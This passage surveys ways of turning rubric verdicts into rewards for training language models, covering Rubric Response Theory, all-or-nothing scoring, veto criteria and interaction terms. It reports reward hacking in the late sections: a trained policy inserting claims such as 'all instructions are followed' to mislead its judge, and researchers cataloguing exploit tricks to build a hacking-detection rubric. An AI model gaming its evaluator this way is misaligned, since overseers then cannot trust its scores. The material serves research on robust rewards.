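Even at full weight, the two scores can make up for each other. An answer with a perfect rubric score and a global score of 0.2 earns 0.6, the same as an answer with 0.6 on both. One would expect an answer whose parts pass but whose whole fails to have a rubric score far above its global score. The researchers acknowledge that their formula doesn't resolve severe disagreement between the scores. Taking the lower of the two would give the first answer 0.2, but a single harsh rating could then take away the credit for a good answer.

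### Verdicts as evidence of a hidden quality

Exam designers have long used item response theory, which estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers to questions of unequal difficulty, instead of counting points. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* applies this to rubrics with a method called Rubric Response Theory (RRT). RRT assumes that each answer has a hidden quality $z$, and the reward is the value of $z$ that best fits all the verdicts together.

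Each criterion $j$ has two parameters. Its difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting it, and its discrimination $a_j$ is how sharply that chance rises around this point. The chance of meeting the criterion is

$$P(c_j = 1 \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. A small network predicts both parameters from the text of the prompt and the criterion, then keeps adjusting them to the verdicts on the policy's latest answers. The method also assumes local independence, which means that among answers of equal quality, meeting one criterion makes meeting another neither more nor less likely. The probabilities can then simply be multiplied, and the reward is

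$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \Big[\sum_j \log P(c_j \mid z) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big]$$

The last term reflects the prior assumption that most answers are near average quality, which is set at 0, with variance $\sigma^2$.

The two criteria for the drug trial make a small example. Suppose that reporting the result correctly has difficulty 0, using it well has difficulty 2, and both discriminations and $\sigma$ are 1. An average answer then reports the trial correctly half of the time but uses the result well only 2 percent of the time. An answer of quality 2 does so 98 and 50 percent of the time. The rewards, and the advantages if these four answers form a GRPO group, are:

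| Answer | Sum | Advantage | RRT | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True report, used well | 1.0 | +1.41 | 1.39 | +1.34 |
| False report, used well | 0.5 | 0 | 0.62 | +0.20 |
| True report, used badly | 0.5 | 0 | 0.43 | −0.08 |
| False report, used badly | 0 | −1.41 | −0.52 | −1.47 |

RRT breaks the tie between the two middle answers, but it favours the one that recommends a harmful drug. Under RRT, meeting a hard criterion is stronger evidence of quality than meeting an easy one, so the careful argument from a false result scores higher than the true report. The ranking doesn't depend on which criterion gives the other its value, so it would reverse if accurate reporting were the harder criterion to meet.

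A reward has to reflect what the answer is worth to its reader, and a skillful argument for a false result is worth little. The inference might still be reasonable as a guess about the writer, since someone who argues that carefully is probably more capable.

### More verdicts met, more reward

This problem comes from a general property of the reward, not from the numbers in the example. The researchers prove that an answer always earns a higher reward than another if it meets all the same criteria and at least one more. They present this as desirable, and it is when a rubric's criteria are all signs of the same quality. But it also means that a failed prerequisite can never cancel the credit for a criterion that depends on it. The palace's longitude alone always earns more than no coordinates, and the itinerary with both the 9:00 train and the 9:00 flight always earns more than the itinerary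 with only one.

The choice of curve matters too. Many models of this kind replace $\Phi$ with the logistic curve $L(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. At the best-fitting quality, the slope of the expression in brackets is zero, which then gives

$$\sum_j a_j c_j = \sum_j a_j L\big(a_j(\hat z-b_j)\big) + \frac{\hat z}{\sigma^2}$$

The right side increases with $\hat z$ and is the same function for every answer to the prompt. The answer with the larger weighted sum of marks on the left therefore always has the larger reward. Difficulty can change the distances between rewards but not the ranking.

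With all discriminations equal, the logistic curve gave the same reward to both answers in every pair that met the same number of criteria. The researchers chose the normal curve to avoid these ties. Under the same condition, it gave different rewards to 83.3 percent of such pairs in medicine and 39.3 percent in science. RRT therefore does more than reweight the sum, but the extra distinctions come from how surprising a verdict is, not from how the criteria relate to each other.

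The researchers checked local independence and found that the fitted quality explains 72.8 to 85.3 percent of what one verdict reveals about another. The remaining dependence was concentrated among criteria with similar wording. This result supports summarising the verdicts with one number, but it doesn't test whether each criterion has value on its own.

Mutually exclusive criteria conflict with another assumption, that every criterion is more likely to be met as quality rises. Even the best itinerary meets exactly one of the train and flight criteria. The researchers limit RRT to rubrics whose criteria all reflect one shared quality, and suggest that a model with several hidden qualities could handle rubrics with tradeoffs.

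### What RRT gained in training

The main experiment trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of rubrics, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. On average, the untrained policy met 71.0 percent of the criteria, the policy trained on the sum met 73.4 percent, and the policy trained with RRT met 75.1 percent. Other policies didn't show the same 1.7-point gain over the sum. RRT was 0.2 points behind with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points ahead with Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure comes from one training run, so the smaller differences mean little.

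The typical answer from each of the three policies was also 11 to 48 percent shorter after training with RRT than after training on the sum, and it met about as many criteria or more. The shorter answers might contain less padding, which would be worth more than 1.7 points, but the share of criteria met doesn't measure whether each answer improved as a whole.

RRT can also save money by judging only the criteria that should be most informative about the current answers. With half of the criteria judged, the policy's score stayed within 0.1 points of the score from training on the sum of all the criteria. By the method's estimate, a criterion is most informative when an answer has an even chance of meeting it. A criterion that 99 percent of answers meet is about a ninth as informative, if it discriminates equally well. The method would therefore tend to skip a safety check that almost every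 answer passes, even though the rare failure may be the one that matters. A team that uses this method should probably judge such criteria every time.

### All or nothing over a full checklist

The opposite approach is to ignore partial success altogether. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions and gave a reward of 1 only if an answer met every criterion in its rubric. They compared this with the share of criteria met and with the average of the two. The test reports the percentage of answers that meet all their criteria:

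| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.4 |
| Share of criteria met | 53.6 |
| Average of the two rewards | 55.7 |
| All or nothing | 58.1 |

All-or-nothing scoring gained three times as much as partial credit. The score of 55.7 reported for averaging the two rewards is doubtful, because its three category scores have a mean of 52.8. If 52.8 is correct, averaging was no better than partial credit, but all-or-nothing scoring still did best.

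The comparison favours the strict reward because it rewards exactly what the test measures. One of the rubrics is for a list of hikes in the Ozarks and includes criteria for the number of hikes, their order and the format of the headings. An answer whose only fault is that its headings are bold but not italic and underlined meets six of the seven criteria. Partial credit gives it 0.86, and all-or-nothing scoring gives it 0. The answer is incomplete by the test's standards, but most hikers would still find it useful, so this isn't a joint requirement like the one for the palace's coordinates.

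He et al. suggest that the strict reward encourages the policy to meet every criterion instead of a subset. They also suggest that partial credit may be noisier, because the judge can be wrong about any criterion. The second explanation is less convincing, since an answer loses its whole reward under the strict rule if the judge wrongly rejects it on one criterion, but only a fraction under partial credit.

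The conditions also suited a strict reward. The untrained model already met every criterion on about half of the test prompts, and the rubrics for single-turn prompts average only 7.4 criteria. If a policy meets each of seven criteria 90 percent of the time, independently, 48 percent of its answers earn the reward, and most groups of eight answers contain both successes and failures. With 30 criteria, about the length of a medical rubric in RubricHub, 4 percent would earn it, and about 70 percent of groups would contain no successes.

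Partial credit can also produce complete answers. In a smaller experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), Qwen3-4B trained on an additive score over the single-turn prompts from the same benchmark. On 81 held-out prompts, the number of answers with full marks rose from 21 to 30, and the average answer became a third shorter. The gain is small, but it suggests that an additive score does less harm when its criteria are a short, human-written list of what the user explicitly asked for. Such a list offers few easy points for extra material.

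A policy can mislead the judge even with a full checklist. In early experiments by He and colleagues, the policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. They fine-tuned the judge on expert verdicts and added two criteria to every rubric, one against artifacts such as verbose self-evaluation and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. They report that this solved the problem. Under all-or-nothing scoring, failing either criterion removes the whole reward, while in an equally weighted sum it would remove about a tenth.

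### Vetoes

A veto gives a few criteria this power and lets the rest earn partial credit. *CARE* (2026) uses it against reward hacking. With $r$ for the ordinary rubric reward and $v_k$ for the verdicts on the veto criteria, each 0 or 1, the reward becomes

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \prod_k v_k$$

In *CARE*, failing one veto criterion makes the whole reward zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* has a similar rule for essential parts of the task, but the veto criteria in *CARE* are constraints added to stop exploits.

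*V-Rubrics* (2026) applies a veto to questions about images. Its reward combines a mark for the right final answer with partial credit for the rubric. A confirmed Pitfall violation (one of the listed errors) cancels both, even when the final answer is correct. The judge sees only the answer and the criterion, not the image, so the criterion has to describe the error well enough for the judge to recognise it from the text.

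A veto stops passes on other criteria from making up for the failures it covers, and it can also enforce a relation between parts of an answer if a criterion tests that relation directly. Fuse-replacement instructions that put opening the box before switching off the power scored 0.9 when step order was one of ten criteria. If that criterion is a veto, they score 0. But someone still has to think of the criterion, and a single false alarm removes the whole reward. If a rubric has five veto criteria and the judge wrongly fails a good answer on each of them 2 percent of the time, independently, about one good answer in ten gets no reward.

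Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, based some of their veto criteria on how policies behaved in training. They looked for answers with unusually high rewards in early runs and sorted the tricks those answers used into recurring patterns. From these they wrote a rubric for detecting reward hacking, which they used in all later stages. The rubric prevented the reward spikes that had ruined earlier runs and let the team train for longer. Nobody has to foresee the exploits with this approach, but it catches only those that someone has already recognised in a policy's answers.

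### Paying for combinations

Huang and colleagues also depart from a sum in three other ways. First, saturation shrinks the added reward for improving a quality that is already good. This prevents an answer from making up for a serious weakness by excelling at one thing, though it could still gain modest rewards from many others. Second, they widen the differences between high scores, so that good answers are easier to tell apart during training. Third, an interaction term changes the reward when an answer meets two criteria together.

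They describe interaction terms in words, but the earlier examples show what such terms can do. Let $x$ and $y$ be two marks, each 0 or 1:

| Relation | Only $x$ met | Only $y$ met | Both met | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude ($x$) and latitude ($y$) | 0 | 0 | 1 | $xy$ |
| True evidence ($x$) and its use ($y$) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | $0.5x + 0.5xy$ |
| Train ($x$) or flight ($y$) | 1 | 1 | 0 | $x + y - 2xy$ |

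The product $xy$ handles all three cases, including mutual exclusion, which GEAR, RRT and all-or-nothing scoring cannot handle. The negative term in the last row lowers the reward when the answer meets one more criterion, which none of those methods allows.

Choosing the terms is difficult because a rubric with seven criteria has 21 pairs and one with 30 has 435, and the right sign and size for each pair's term depend on what the user wants. A term that is wrongly negative would penalize answers for being complete. Pairwise terms also don't cover a requirement that three or more criteria hold together, and no combination of verdicts can detect a wrong order or a contradiction that no criterion checks for.

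Huang and colleagues' full system raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score on seven benchmarks, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, from 65.3 to 70.5. The system combined the aggregation rules with more than 10,000 rubrics, careful data selection and two stages of training, so the gain doesn't show how much the vetoes or the interaction terms contributed.
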